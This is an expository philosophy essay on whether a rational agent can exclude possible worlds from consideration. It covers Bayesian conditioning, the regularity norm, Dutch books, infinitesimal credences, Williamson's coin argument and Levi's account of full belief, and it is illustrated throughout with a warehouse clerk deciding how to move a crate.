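# Can an Agent Coherently Treat Some Possible Worlds as Inconceivable?

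## What it means to exclude a possible world

Philosophers who study belief and choice describe uncertainty in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things might be, detailed enough to settle every question an agent faces. An agent is uncertain when she cannot tell which of several worlds is the actual one. Nobody considers all of these worlds when making a decision. A driver who believes that the bridge ahead is standing plans her route without considering the worlds where it collapsed overnight. She excludes those worlds, and "exclude" here covers any way of leaving a world out of a decision.

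Excluding some possible worlds from consideration looks sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the standard theory of rational belief. On that theory, an agent who assigns a world zero probability can never raise that probability, whatever she observes. Yet a driver who has excluded the worlds where the bridge is down should consider them again if she finds police tape across the road. Whether she can do this and stay coherent throughout depends a good deal on what excluding a world means.

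### Worlds, credence and choice

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, a possible world need only specify the features that matter in the context, although the entry first compares worlds to volumes in a giant library, each containing the complete history of one possible reality. For example, someone who wonders who the next mayor of Vienna will be doesn't need to distinguish between two worlds that differ only in whether the mayor is left-handed. A proposition is the set of worlds where it is true. A world is logically possible if it is free of contradiction, whether or not anyone can check that it is.

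A credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Bayesians require a rational agent's credences to obey the axioms of probability. If there are finitely many worlds, the credences in them must add up to 1, and the credence in a proposition must equal the sum of the credences in the worlds where it is true. One traditional way to measure a credence is by the highest price the agent would pay for a bet that returns $1 if the proposition is true. This measure is imperfect. Someone may happily stake $5.50 against $4.50 on sunshine tomorrow but, though equally confident, refuse to stake $550 against $450 because she cannot afford the larger loss.

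Credences change by conditioning, or Bayes' rule. When the agent becomes certain of some evidence E, she drops the worlds that conflict with E and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1 again. For a hypothesis H this gives

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

a ratio that makes sense only if P(E) is above zero. The rule also comes with provisos that are easy to overlook. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy spells out, it applies to an agent who becomes certain of E and changes in no other way: she forgets nothing, does not fall into doubt about her earlier beliefs and acquires no new concepts. So an agent who thinks better of an old belief, or who thinks of something for the first time, has already stepped outside the rule.

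Decision theorists connect credence to action through expected utility. An act's expected utility is the value of its outcome in each world multiplied by the credence in that world, summed over all worlds. The rational act is the one with the highest expected utility.

### The clerk and the crate

Suppose a warehouse clerk believes, with credence 0.999, that a crate holds no explosives. She can send it up in the lift, which gains 10 if she is right and loses 100,000 if she is wrong, or carry it by hand, which gains 8 either way.

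| | No explosives (0.999) | Explosives (0.001) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 10 | −100,000 | −90.01 |
| Carry by hand | 8 | 8 | 8 |

She should carry the crate if she counts both worlds, but use the lift, by 10 to 8, if she excludes the explosive one. Exclusion changes the decision here because the explosive world, even at a credence of one in a thousand, contributes −100 to the value of the lift. With both worlds counted, the lift would be better only if her credence in explosives were below about 1 in 50,000.

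*Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment* (Ross and Schroeder 2011) compares two cases. Sarah cannot tell the almond butter sandwich from the peanut butter one by looking, but Hannah has told her that the almond butter one is on the right of the refrigerator shelf. When a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, Sarah points to the sandwich on the right. When the visitor is a nephew whom peanut butter would kill, she gives him tuna. Her evidence about the shelf is the same in both cases, but a mistake would do far more harm in the second. That difference seems to bear on whether she may proceed as though a mistake were out of the question.

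The clerk can also learn. Let a detector sound with probability 0.99 if there are explosives in the crate and 0.01 if there are none. Before she switches it on, she has four worlds to consider:

- explosives and an alarm: 0.00099
- explosives and silence: 0.00001
- no explosives and an alarm: 0.00999
- no explosives and silence: 0.98901

An alarm rules out the two worlds in which the detector stays silent. The probabilities of the remaining worlds add up to 0.01098, and the explosive world's share is 0.00099 / 0.01098, or about 0.09. A second alarm, independent of the first given what is in the crate, raises that to about 0.91.

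If she instead starts with credence 0 in explosives, both explosive worlds have credence 0, and 0 divided by anything positive is 0. After ten alarms her credence in explosives is still 0, and she has to conclude that all ten were false alarms, a run with a probability of 1 in 100 billion billion.

### Three kinds of exclusion

The clerk who starts at zero illustrates only one way to exclude a possible world. She includes the world with explosives among those she considers and gives it zero credence.

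When there are infinitely many worlds, even zero credence may not exclude a world. If a real number between 0 and 1 is picked at random, each particular number has probability zero, yet one of them is picked. Zaman's *On the Impossibility of Events of Zero Probability* begins from this puzzle and reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi concluded from it that events of probability zero may still be "seriously possible", his term for being consistent with the agent's full beliefs. Zaman offers a consistent way to hold that such events are impossible. Others have tried to use conditional credences to distinguish possible events of probability zero from impossible ones. According to Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, proposals of this sort by de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran all face a counterexample. This complication does not arise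 for the clerk, who has only a handful of worlds.

Alternatively, she may set the explosive world aside for the decision while still giving it a credence of 0.001. Ross and Schroeder call this treating a proposition as true, which means weighing her options by the same procedure she would use conditional on that proposition. Their example is Renzo, who has twenty minutes to return a DVD. The express train costs $3 and gets him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2, but it has an even chance of skipping his stop and leaving him with a $5 fine. He decides that saving a dollar is not worth the risk. He ignores the possibilities that the fare has gone up, that the train is running late, or that someone will mug him on the way. His credence in each of these stays above zero, but he leaves them out because he doesn't have time to consider them all before the shop closes.

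His difficulty is general. Thirty independent yes-or-no questions make more than a billion worlds. An agent has to set some worlds aside by default, because she can't always reason first about which ones to set aside. Ross and Schroeder point out that this reasoning would either ignore some worlds itself, and so require earlier reasoning about those, or have to consider every world, which was the impossible task to begin with.

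Lastly, the explosive world may be missing from the clerk's set of possibilities, perhaps because it has never crossed her mind that a crate could hold explosives. Such a world is inconceivable for her and has no credence, not even zero. Hájek and Lin (2017), in *A Tale of Two Epistemologies?*, allow for such gaps in credence. They note that a rational agent need not assign a credence to every proposition, or even to every proposition she could think. They add that these gaps need not be permanent, because for any given proposition she may be able to extend her credences to cover it. Zeros and gaps also differ in probability theory. Hájek, in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, lists assigning zero to a genuine possibility and making no assignment as separate kinds of trouble.

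All three clerks get the same sum, 10 against 8, when choosing between lift and hand, but their responses differ when the alarm sounds. The clerk with zero credence in explosives stays at zero. The clerk who set the explosives aside moves from 0.001 to about 0.09, and has reason to take them back into account. The clerk who never thought of explosives can only suppose that the machine is faulty. To do better, she has to think of the missing world and assign it a credence, neither of which she can do by conditioning.

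### Belief and high credence

Which of these clerks believes that the crate is safe depends on what belief is. Jackson defines it as the attitude of taking a proposition to be the case, which does not come in degrees. The clerk's 0.999 is a degree of confidence, and philosophers disagree about how confidence and belief are connected.

The obvious proposal, that belief is credence above some threshold, leads to Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Suppose the warehouse holds a thousand crates and the clerk knows that exactly one contains explosives. Her credence that any given crate is safe is 0.999. If that is enough for belief, she believes of each crate that it is safe. If she also believes whatever her beliefs jointly entail, she believes that all thousand are safe, which contradicts what she knows. The same problem arises for any higher threshold below 1 if there are enough crates. Kyburg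 concluded that a rational agent need not believe the conjunction of her beliefs, while many others have rejected the threshold proposal.

Full belief is more demanding. It means taking a proposition as certain, so that its falsity is not a live possibility for the agent. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Probability 1*, Greco defends the view that belief requires credence 1. His main reason is that an agent with a limited mind first uses her beliefs to cut the possibilities down to a manageable few, and only then spreads her credence over those that are left. A proposition true in all of the remaining worlds automatically gets credence 1. The view also fits the way people talk. "Very probably the crate is safe" is weaker than "the crate is safe", and it would be odd if someone could be entitled to the flat statement while holding the doubt that the hedged one expresses.

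On Greco's account, the clerk with credence 0.999 does not yet believe anything about the crate, at least not for the purpose of choosing how to move it, but on a threshold account she does. The example is deliberately neutral between the two accounts because they lead to different solutions to the puzzle.

### Five claims that cannot all hold

The puzzle consists of five claims, each with something to be said for it.

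1. To believe a hypothesis is to rule out the worlds where it is false.
2. To rule out a world is to give it zero credence.
3. Credence rationally changes only by conditioning, which never raises a zero.
4. A rational agent can give up any contingent belief on enough evidence.
5. Rational agents believe contingent hypotheses, that is, hypotheses that could be true and could be false.

Suppose a rational clerk believes that the crate is safe, as claim 5 permits. She then gives zero credence to the worlds where the crate is explosive, by claims 1 and 2. Their credence stays at zero no matter how many alarms go off, by claim 3, so she goes on believing that the crate is safe, by claims 1 and 2. But according to claim 4, enough alarms should be able to make her stop believing it.

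Claim 2 is probably the one that people outside philosophy would find strangest, but a theorem supports it. Suppose an agent believes all and only the propositions to which she gives credence 1, and updates by conditioning. Peter Gärdenfors proved that her beliefs then change in accordance with the AGM postulates, the best-known principles for revising beliefs, wherever conditioning has a defined result. Her beliefs are also consistent and include everything they entail, which the threshold account failed to ensure. The difficulty is with betting. Roorda, whose objections the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, observes that one can fully believe that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth American president and still decline a bet that pays a dollar if he was and costs a million if he was not. An agent with credence 1 ought to take it. The clerk who sends the crate up for 2 extra points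 is taking a similar bet.

The arithmetic in Claim 3 holds only for evidence that had some credence to begin with. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian defeat of certainties*, proposes that an agent may also condition on propositions to which she had given credence zero, using a theory of conditional probability that goes back to Andrei Kolmogorov. A clerk who opens the crate and sees dynamite could change her mind this way. Alarms alone still wouldn't change her mind, because she had always given false alarms some credence, and the old ratio applies to evidence of that kind. A drawback of the proposal is that her ordinary credences no longer determine what she should think when she gets evidence she had given credence zero, so her conditional credences have to be a separate part of her state of mind.

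An older repair, by Richard Jeffrey, lets an agent learn by shifting her credence across a set of alternatives, without becoming certain of anything new. But it cannot raise the clerk's credence in the explosive world if that credence is already zero. Jeffrey's formula makes her new credence in that world the sum of her old credences in it conditional on each alternative, weighted by her new credences in the alternatives, and every term in that sum is zero.

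As for claim 4, hardly anybody wants to give it up. Rescorla describes a scientist who conditions on the result of an experiment and later learns that her assistant misreported the measurement. If she could only ever condition in the ordinary way, she would remain certain of the wrong result in the face of overwhelming evidence. The main views on exclusion all keep claim 4 and look for the fault elsewhere:

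- On the view that no possible world may get zero credence, a norm that goes by the name of regularity, claim 5 goes, or claim 1 if 0.999 may still count as belief.
- On the view that full belief rules worlds out and can be given up, claim 3 goes; for Levi changes of full belief are nothing exceptional, and they can take place independently of changes in probability judgement.
- On the view that excluded worlds keep a lower rank, claim 2 goes, because to rule a world out is to place it further down an ordering from which evidence can bring it back up.
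- On the view that exclusion belongs to one decision at a time, claim 2 goes if the world keeps its credence, as Ross and Schroeder have it; Greco keeps claim 2 and rejects claim 3, since he allows an agent to undo an earlier conditioning.
- On the view that some worlds are absent rather than ruled out, claim 3 goes, because an agent's credences also have to change when she thinks of something new.

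### Which worlds are possible at all

So far the clerk has known what her options for belief are. A safe crate and an explosive crate are both consistent possibilities, and she only has to decide how much credence each deserves. A finite reasoner often doesn't know what the options are.

Suppose the depot stores explosives in a crate if and only if its serial number is prime, and this crate's serial number is two hundred digits long. The clerk knows the rule and can read the number, but she cannot tell whether it is prime. Arithmetic settles the question, so one of her two worlds contains a contradiction, and she does not know which. Since most numbers of that length are not prime, it seems sensible for her to have a low credence that the crate holds explosives. The standard theory counts this as a mistake because it requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical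 truth and of everything that follows from one's beliefs. This requirement follows from how the theory uses worlds. Provably equivalent sentences are true in the same worlds and so express the same proposition, and a provable sentence is true in all worlds and so gets credence 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that ordinary agents do not always recognise even the theorems of elementary logic.

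This is a problem for every way of sorting worlds into those that count and those that do not. An agent who resolves to exclude only impossible worlds cannot do so, because she cannot always identify them. She may assign credence to a world that a long enough calculation would have ruled out, or exclude a consistent one through a mistake in her reasoning. If that mistake left her certain of a logical falsehood, Claim 4 does not help her, since it is only about contingent beliefs.

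It also weakens the case for claim 3. Staffel and De Bona (2023) note that the standard arguments for conditioning assume logically infallible agents, who, unlike the clerk with her pencil, have no logical facts left to learn. They replace logical possibility with "personal possibility" and derive a generalised form of conditioning for agents who may learn falsehoods, including logical ones. Whether the resulting framework still models norms of rationality is a further question. They discuss five interpretations of their results, three that accept them and two that reject them, and find one of each kind unsatisfactory.

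## The view that no possible world may get zero credence

Regularity is the norm that every possible proposition gets a credence above zero. A clerk who starts with credence 0 in explosives violates it before she switches the detector on. Defenders of the norm see no need to explain how her credence could rise from zero, because it should never have been zero. To resolve the puzzle, they need only reject the assumption that a rational clerk who believes the crate is safe has ruled out the explosive worlds, since on their view she at most thinks those worlds very improbable.

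Abner Shimony and John Kemeny connected the norm with betting in 1955. Rudolf Carnap, Robert Stalnaker, David Lewis and Brian Skyrms later defended it too, and Lewis and Skyrms added an argument about learning.

### A bet that can only lose

Suppose an agent considers it fair to buy or sell a bet at a price equal to her credence times the stake. If her credences break the axioms of probability, a bookmaker can offer her a Dutch book, a set of bets that she finds individually acceptable but that together lose her money whatever happens. A weak Dutch book loses her money in at least one possible outcome and makes her money in none. An agent whose credences expose her to neither kind of Dutch book is strictly coherent, in Carnap's phrase.

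An agent who gives even one possible world zero credence is open to a weak Dutch book. Suppose a colleague asks the clerk to promise him $1,000 if the crate turns out to hold explosives. Her credence in explosives is 0, so her fair price for the promise is 0 × $1,000, and she should be willing to make it for nothing. She then loses $1,000 if the crate holds explosives and gains nothing if it is safe. Skyrms objects to such a bet because "we can possibly lose it but cannot possibly win it" (quoted in Easwaran 2014, *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*). A clerk with a credence of one in a million would ask for at least a tenth of a cent. According to Tang's *Regularity Reformulated*, Shimony argued that strict coherence requires regularity, Kemeny argued that regularity is enough for strict coherence, and Carnap concluded that an agent has one exactly when she has the other.

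Easwaran thinks the argument rests on an unnecessary assumption, that a bet at exactly the price of credence times stake must count as fair. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works if we assume only that bets at better prices are favourable. If the clerk values a $1 bet on a safe crate at 60 cents and a $1 bet on an unsafe one at 50 cents, a bookmaker can sell her the bets for 59 and 49 cents. She finds both bets favourable and is certain to lose 8 cents. The argument for regularity fails under this weaker assumption, because any fee above zero gives the clerk something to win. At a fee of exactly zero, her credence does not settle the matter, and she can turn the promise down because it can only lose her money.

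This keeps her from giving the promise away, but at credence 0 she must still regard one cent as a good price for a promise to pay $1,000, or $1 billion. Timothy Williamson has pressed a version of this point in which the agent risks torture for a penny. Easwaran replies that the argument would count equally against credences just short of certainty, and that risk aversion makes people's judgements about extreme stakes unreliable. That reply is partly fair, but a clerk whose credence in explosives is one in a billion asks for more as the stake rises, and wants about a dollar for the billion-dollar promise, while the clerk at zero would take a penny for a promise of any size.

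### Starting at zero

Lewis's best-known argument, from 1980, is that an agent who starts with zero credence in a possibility and learns by conditioning would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". The clerk whose credence stays at 0 through ten alarms is such an agent. The argument assumes that, for any possible hypothesis, there should be some evidence that would convince a reasonable agent of it.

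He also gave an argument about the evidence rather than the hypothesis. An agent with no information about the world might later learn any proposition that is true in some possible world, and she ought to be able to condition on whatever she learns. But the ratio in Bayes' rule is undefined when the evidence has zero credence, so she must start with nonzero credence in everything she might learn.

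Easwaran answers both arguments by denying that this ratio defines conditional credence. On other accounts, such as the one Rescorla takes from Kolmogorov, learning a proposition with credence zero can raise the credence of another above zero. A defender of regularity might object that nobody ever learns a proposition with credence zero, since typical examples, such as the exact point where a dart lands, are too precise to observe. Easwaran replies that, if so, it isn't stubborn never to come to believe one.

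His reply is more convincing for the dart example than for the crate example. A clerk who would believe there was dynamite if she saw it, but not if any number of alarms went off, meets the standard that some evidence should change her mind. She still seems stubborn, because alarms are just the kind of evidence that ought to count.

Another, simpler argument for regularity is that a possible event is surely more likely than a contradiction, and this difference is lost if both get credence 0. Easwaran calls this the "numerical fallacy". A Bayesian describes an agent by a set of worlds as well as by numbers, and that set already distinguishes the two, since a contradiction is true in none of the worlds and a possible event with credence 0 is true in at least one.

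### Four readings of "possible"

Whether the clerk may assign a credence of zero depends on what "possible" means, and defenders of the norm have used the word in different senses. Tang distinguishes four, including epistemic, doxastic and metaphysical possibility. A proposition is epistemically possible for an agent if it is compatible with what she knows, and doxastically possible if it is compatible with what she believes. It is metaphysically possible if it is true in at least one of the worlds that Lewis counts as possible. Many philosophers think these exclude any world where water is not H2O, although logic alone is not enough to establish this.

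| Sense of "possible" | Whose version | Credence 1 that water is H2O? | Credence 1 that no asteroid hit Earth in 400 BCE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Shimony, Kemeny, Carnap | No | No |
| Metaphysical | Lewis | Yes, if it is a necessary truth | No |
| Epistemic | Stalnaker | Yes, if she knows it | Yes, if she knows it |
| Doxastic | Hájek, who formulates it without endorsing it | Yes, if she believes it | Yes, if she believes it |

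The logical and metaphysical versions seem too strict. Your own existence is not a necessary truth, but it would be odd to call you irrational for being certain of it. Someone having an experience of blackness may rationally be certain that she is having it. An omniscient being would be certain of every truth, including contingent ones, and that would not seem irrational.

Tang uses these cases to find a gap in Shimony's argument. A credence of 1 can lead to a losing bet only if the agent could have that credence while the proposition is false. This is impossible for the proposition that she exists, since she has to exist in order to bet. So Tang proposes a narrower norm, on which an agent should give a proposition credence 1 only if reasoning alone rules out her doing so while the proposition is false. She may then be certain that she exists, if reasoning alone rules out her being certain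 of this while it is false, but not that an asteroid missed the Earth in 400 BCE.

The epistemic and doxastic versions, by contrast, permit too much. If the clerk fully believes that her crate is safe, the explosive worlds are not doxastically possible for her, and she may give them zero credence without breaking the norm. Tang adds that the doxastic version may be impossible to violate. If credence 1 is enough for belief, anyone who gives a proposition credence 1 makes its falsity doxastically impossible for them. Defenders of full belief could accept this version and still exclude as many worlds as before. The clerk's zero credence is irrational only on the logical version, the metaphysical version or Tang's own.

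### Zeros that come from evidence

On those stricter readings, an agent who conditions soon stops being regular. Before the detector goes on, the clerk has nonzero credence in each of her four worlds. When it sounds, her credence in the two silent worlds drops from nearly 99 per cent in total to zero. Both worlds are free of contradiction, so she has broken the norm by following Bayes' rule.

Lewis avoids the conflict by applying regularity only to initial credences, those of a hypothetical rational agent who has learned nothing about the world. Evidence may later lower some credences to zero. This fits the worry about stubbornness, which concerned an agent's starting credences. But it doesn't help someone whose evidence was mistaken, like Rescorla's scientist, or the clerk if what she heard was really a lorry reversing outside.

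Jeffrey's rule prevents these zeros. Suppose the warehouse is noisy and the clerk becomes only 90 per cent confident that she heard the alarm. Her old credence in explosives was about 0.09 conditional on an alarm and 0.00001 conditional on silence, so her new one is 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.00001, or about 0.081. All four worlds keep some credence. If a colleague then mentions the lorry, and her confidence in the alarm falls to 1 per cent, the rule lowers her credence in explosives to about 0.0009. An agent who starts regular stays regular as long as she never becomes wholly certain of her evidence.

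A drawback of Jeffrey's rule is that the figure of 90 per cent has to come from outside it. Bayes' rule determines her new credences once she knows what her evidence is, whereas Jeffrey's leaves open how confident an indistinct noise should make her. Jeffrey's rule also does not strengthen Lewis's arguments about learning. As Easwaran points out, it relies on the same conditional credences as Bayes' rule and gives no result where they are undefined.

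### Too many worlds for too little credence

Regularity is easy to satisfy with the clerk's four worlds, but it can be impossible with infinitely many. Credences can't total more than 1, so at most one world can have a credence above 1/2, at most two can have credences above 1/3, and in general fewer than n worlds can have credences above 1/n. Every positive real number is greater than 1/n for some n, so an agent can list all the worlds to which she gives positive credence by starting with any above 1/2, then adding any others above 1/3, and so on. Some infinite sets, such as the points on a line, are uncountable, which means they are too large for any such list. An agent with uncountably many worlds must therefore give zero to some of them, however unevenly she spreads her credence.

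Easwaran's main example is a dart that is equally likely to land anywhere on a board. The vertical line through the middle lies inside a strip one hundredth as wide as the board, inside another a thousandth as wide, and so on, so the probability of hitting the line is lower than any positive real number, even though the dart might hit it. A more realistic example is a physical constant whose exact value measurement has not settled. Easwaran uses the speed of light, but concedes in a note that the definition of the metre fixes its value and that another constant would be a better example.

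Skyrms and Lewis responded by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. In the 1960s Abraham Robinson showed that there are consistent number systems, the hyperreals, which contain infinitesimals and otherwise obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. His proof needs only compactness, a standard theorem of logic. It starts with every truth of a certain simple kind about the real numbers and adds statements that a new number c is greater than 0, less than 1/2, less than 1/3, and so on. Any finite selection of these statements is true when c is some small enough real number. By compactness, there is then a structure in which all the statements are true, and c is infinitesimal in that structure.

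If probabilities can be infinitesimal, the line on the dartboard can have a positive probability. But the defender of regularity then has to give up countable additivity, the rule that for an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events, the probability that one of them occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. This is because sums of infinitely many infinitesimals need not exist. She keeps the rule for finitely many events.

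### Infinitely many heads

Williamson argued in 2007 that infinitesimals do not save regularity. Someone tosses a fair coin once a second for ever. It could land heads every time, so by regularity that outcome has some positive probability, which we can call x. Let y be the probability that every toss from the second onwards lands heads. All the tosses land heads just in case the first does and the rest do. The first toss is fair and independent of the rest, so

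x = y / 2.

But the tosses from the second onwards form an endless sequence of fair tosses, one per second, exactly like the whole sequence except that it starts a second later. It would be strange if the delay made a difference, so

y = x.

Together these give x = x/2, so x = 0. Hyperreal numbers obey the same algebra, so x must be 0 even if infinitesimal probabilities are allowed. To illustrate the second equation, Williamson imagines another coin that someone starts tossing one second after the first. Its run of heads should have probability x, because it is the same kind of process as the first coin's run, and probability y, because its tosses match the first coin's remaining tosses and happen at the same moments.

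Critics have disputed the claim that y equals x. Ruth Weintraub replied that the two sequences differ physically, since the times of the later tosses are only some of the times of the whole sequence. Howson (2017), in *Regularity and infinitely tossed coins*, argued that a corrected version of the argument refutes a supposed property of shifted sequences but not regularity. He returned to the disputed premise in *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019). The usual mathematical model gives defenders of regularity a reason to reject it. In that model, each possible outcome of all the tosses is one infinite sequence. Only one such sequence has heads throughout, but two have heads from the second toss onwards, because the first toss can go either way. If each sequence has the same infinitesimal probability, then y should be twice x, as the first equation requires.

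Parker, in *Symmetry Arguments Against Regular Probability*, replies that Howson compared sets in a model, whereas Williamson compared physical events, which differ only in when they begin. Parker also states the principle behind Williamson's comparison. If the laws of nature are the same at all times and places, and if laws and local circumstances determine chances, then two events that differ only in when and where they occur have the same chance. A defender of regularity can consistently reject one of these assumptions, but she would be changing her view of physics to save a norm about belief. This is especially awkward for Lewis, who also held that credences should match known chances.

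She might say instead that endless sequences of tosses are peculiar and that physics need not apply to them in the ordinary way. Parker therefore also uses a case with a single dart. Suppose we mark a point on the rim of a round board, then another one radian (about 57 degrees) further round, and so on forever. The points never coincide, because no whole number of radians adds up to a whole number of turns. Let C be the set of these points. Turning C by one radian moves each point to where the next one was, which gives C without its starting point. Now suppose we throw a dart at the board and draw a line from the centre through the dart to the rim. If the throw favours no direction, the line is as likely to meet C as to meet the rotated set. But C contains every point in the rotated set plus the starting point, so the probability that the line meets the starting point must be zero.

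Someone who accepts regularity may think that C should be more probable because it has an extra point. *More Trouble for Regular Probabilities*, also by Parker, avoids this reply by dividing the rim into seven equal arcs, each a little less than a radian long, so that the part of C in any one arc does not overlap its own rotated copy. If each of the seven parts were as probable as its copy, C would be as probable as the whole rotated set, but regularity implies that C is more probable. So at least one part differs in probability from its copy, even though the two have the same shape and share no points. An agent who respects regularity cannot be indifferent between them, however little she knows about the thrower.

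Parker claims only that a perfectly symmetrical throw seems possible, not that real throws are perfectly symmetrical, and he admits that no uncontroversially realistic example exists yet. It is also uncertain whether anything physical ever picks out an exact point. But defenders of regularity adopted infinitesimals to handle exact points and endless tosses, so if such cases are too unrealistic to count, the defenders have no need for infinitesimals.

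### Can a credence be infinitesimal?

Even where infinitesimals are available, they do little to help an agent learn. Suppose the clerk gives explosives an infinitesimal credence. The detector is 99 times as likely to sound if the crate contains explosives, so each alarm multiplies the odds by 99, and ten alarms multiply them by about 90 billion billion. But an infinitesimal multiplied by any ordinary number is still infinitesimal, so her credence stays below one in a trillion even after ten thousand alarms. She satisfies regularity, but the alarms still can't convince her, just as they couldn't when her credence was zero. Easwaran proves more generally that only evidence that itself had an infinitesimal credence can raise an infinitesimal credence to an ordinary one.

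It is also unclear which infinitesimal to assign to a coin landing heads forever. In a hyperreal system, some whole numbers are larger than every ordinary whole number. If N is one of them, the probability that the first N tosses all land heads ought to be 1/2 to the power N, which is infinitesimal. Those N tosses include all the ordinary ones, so the probability that all the ordinary ones land heads must be at least as great. But for any infinitesimal, we can choose N so that this lower bound exceeds it. The probability of heads forever would then have to be greater than every infinitesimal and smaller than every positive real number, which no number can be. According to Easwaran, the problem is that we cannot single out the ordinary whole numbers as a set within a hyperreal system, and so cannot use the system to calculate the probability of an event that involves exactly those numbers.

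Credences might not come from calculation, so Easwaran also asks what could make it true that an agent has one infinitesimal credence rather than another. He assumes that physical facts fix a person's credences and that real numbers are enough to describe those facts. If so, some function takes real numbers to credences. But the standard axioms of set theory, without the axiom of choice, do not prove that any function takes real numbers to infinitesimals. Easwaran finds it implausible that the link between brains and beliefs is so complicated that those axioms cannot prove it exists. He concludes that no physical agent has hyperreal credences in ordinary propositions.

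Easwaran acknowledges that the argument depends on contestable views about mind and physics, but he thinks it would be wrong to reject those views just to protect regularity. One might object that Bayesian norms are meant for ideal agents. He replies that idealising usually means removing a limitation, as when physicists ignore friction, whereas hyperreal credences would require adding something physical agents do not have. He argues specifically against using Robinson's number system. He leaves open whether other systems with infinitesimals would do better, and does not claim to have refuted regularity outright.

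### Regularity and choice

Hájek thinks that regularity conflicts with the Bayesian theory of rational action. A game that he and Harris Nover described in 2004 shows how such a conflict can arise. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n dollars when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. The sum of these terms approaches about 0.69 in that order, but reordering them can make it approach any other number, or none. Since nothing about the game favours one order, it has no expected value.

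The clerk now has to choose between using the lift and carrying the crate. Either act could, however absurdly, end with somebody making her play this game. If she gives both possibilities positive credence, both calculations include a term with no value, and neither act has an expected utility. She can no longer compare these acts, or any others. If she gives the game zero credence, she can compare 10 with 8 as usual. Defenders of regularity can blame another assumption, for instance that utilities may grow without limit. But a theorist who wants both unlimited utilities and the standard rule for choice seems to have to give some possibilities zero credence.

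Giving up regularity also creates problems. Hájek, in *Staying Regular?*, argues that zeros and gaps in credence can both be rational, but that both cause trouble for conditioning, decision theory and independence. On the usual definition, two events are independent when the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. An event of probability zero then counts as independent of itself, which is absurd. Zeros also cause trouble for decision theory. A free ticket that pays out if the dart hits the middle line has an expected value of zero, the same as no ticket, although it could pay out and cannot lose money. A decision theorist who allows zeros needs a further rule under which she should take the ticket.

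### What a defender can fall back on

One fallback is to separate credence 1 from certainty. Tang suggests that if Bayesians find a way to represent certainty as something more than credence 1, the norm should apply to certainty. An agent could then give probability zero to the dart's hitting the line without being certain that it will miss. This deals with the dartboard, but it gives up the claim that zero credence rules a world out, which is one of the claims regularity was meant to preserve.

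Another option is to apply regularity only where there are finitely many worlds. De Canson (2020), in *Beliefs About the Unobserved*, does this because real agents consider only finitely many options, whether they are guessing the genre of a book or choosing between theories of physics. She also thinks that a formal problem about fitting many credences together is not an appropriate reason to reject a norm about which credences are reasonable. With finitely many worlds, every world can get positive credence without infinitesimals, and the symmetry arguments do not apply, since they all require infinitely many outcomes. If each world also has a finite value, every act has an expected utility.

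De Canson rejects regularity even then, because evidence can create zero credences. If agents were perfect observers, she argues, it would be rational for them to give credence 1 to whatever they observed. She therefore replaces regularity with a weaker norm that she calls humility. It requires a credence strictly between 0 and 1 in every proposition except those that the agent can settle by reasoning alone and those about her evidence. Unlike Lewis's restriction to initial credences, humility applies throughout an agent's life. It allows the clerk to be certain that she heard an alarm, but not to be certain about the contents of a crate she has never opened. An imperfect observer, who might confuse an alarm with a lorry, still has reason to prefer Jeffrey's rule.

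Humility does not specify how much credence an unobserved possibility should get, but the amount hardly matters for learning. Suppose the clerk's credence in explosives is one in 10³⁰. When choosing between lift and hand, she uses the lift, exactly as if she had excluded the explosive world. Yet sixteen alarms would raise her credence in explosives to about 0.99.

The agent must keep more worlds than she can work through, even with only thirty independent questions. To remain humble, she cannot settle any of these questions in advance without evidence. She also cannot be certain of ordinary things she has not checked, such as whether the upper floor is still there. If she leaves out most of these possibilities to decide in time, as Renzo did, she still excludes worlds, though not by giving them zero credence.

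## The view that full belief rules worlds out and can be given up

On the humble view, the clerk is not entitled to be certain that the upper floor of the warehouse is still there until she has looked. Isaac Levi, a philosopher at Columbia University in the American pragmatist tradition, thought that people are certain of many such things and are right to be, because nobody can deliberate without taking something as settled. He also thought that an agent who is certain of something can later give up that certainty.

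### What an agent takes as settled

Levi represents an agent's full beliefs by a corpus, a set of sentences that contains whatever its members jointly entail. A hypothesis is seriously possible for her if it is consistent with her corpus, and she considers only serious possibilities when she deliberates. *A Critical Exposition of Isaac Levi's Epistemology* (Tamminga 2003) quotes Levi's remark that in daily life and in science we "discount utterly" all sorts of logical possibilities, rather than giving them small probabilities. A clerk who fully believes that the crate is safe therefore compares 10 with 8 and uses the lift.

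Olsson's *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi* repeats an example from one of Levi's books. Before the invasion of Iraq, George W. Bush and his associates presumably had no doubt that Saddam Hussein possessed weapons of mass destruction. They saw no serious possibility that he lacked them, and so no point in letting the inspectors continue. They arguably owed the public and the United Nations a justification for this belief, but on Levi's view they did not owe themselves one, because an agent has to justify to herself only changes in her full beliefs.

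Nobody believes everything their beliefs entail, so Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, treats the corpus of full beliefs as a set of commitments. If Jones fully believes that Bill is Joe's father and then learns that Joe is married to Sue, Jones is committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked it out.

An agent's credences depend on her corpus and on what Levi calls her confirmational commitment, a rule that assigns credences for every corpus she might come to hold. The clerk's rule might assign explosives a credence of 0.001 if her corpus leaves the crate's contents open, and about 0.09 if it also includes an alarm. Neither figure applies while she fully believes that the crate is safe, but she will need them if she changes her mind.

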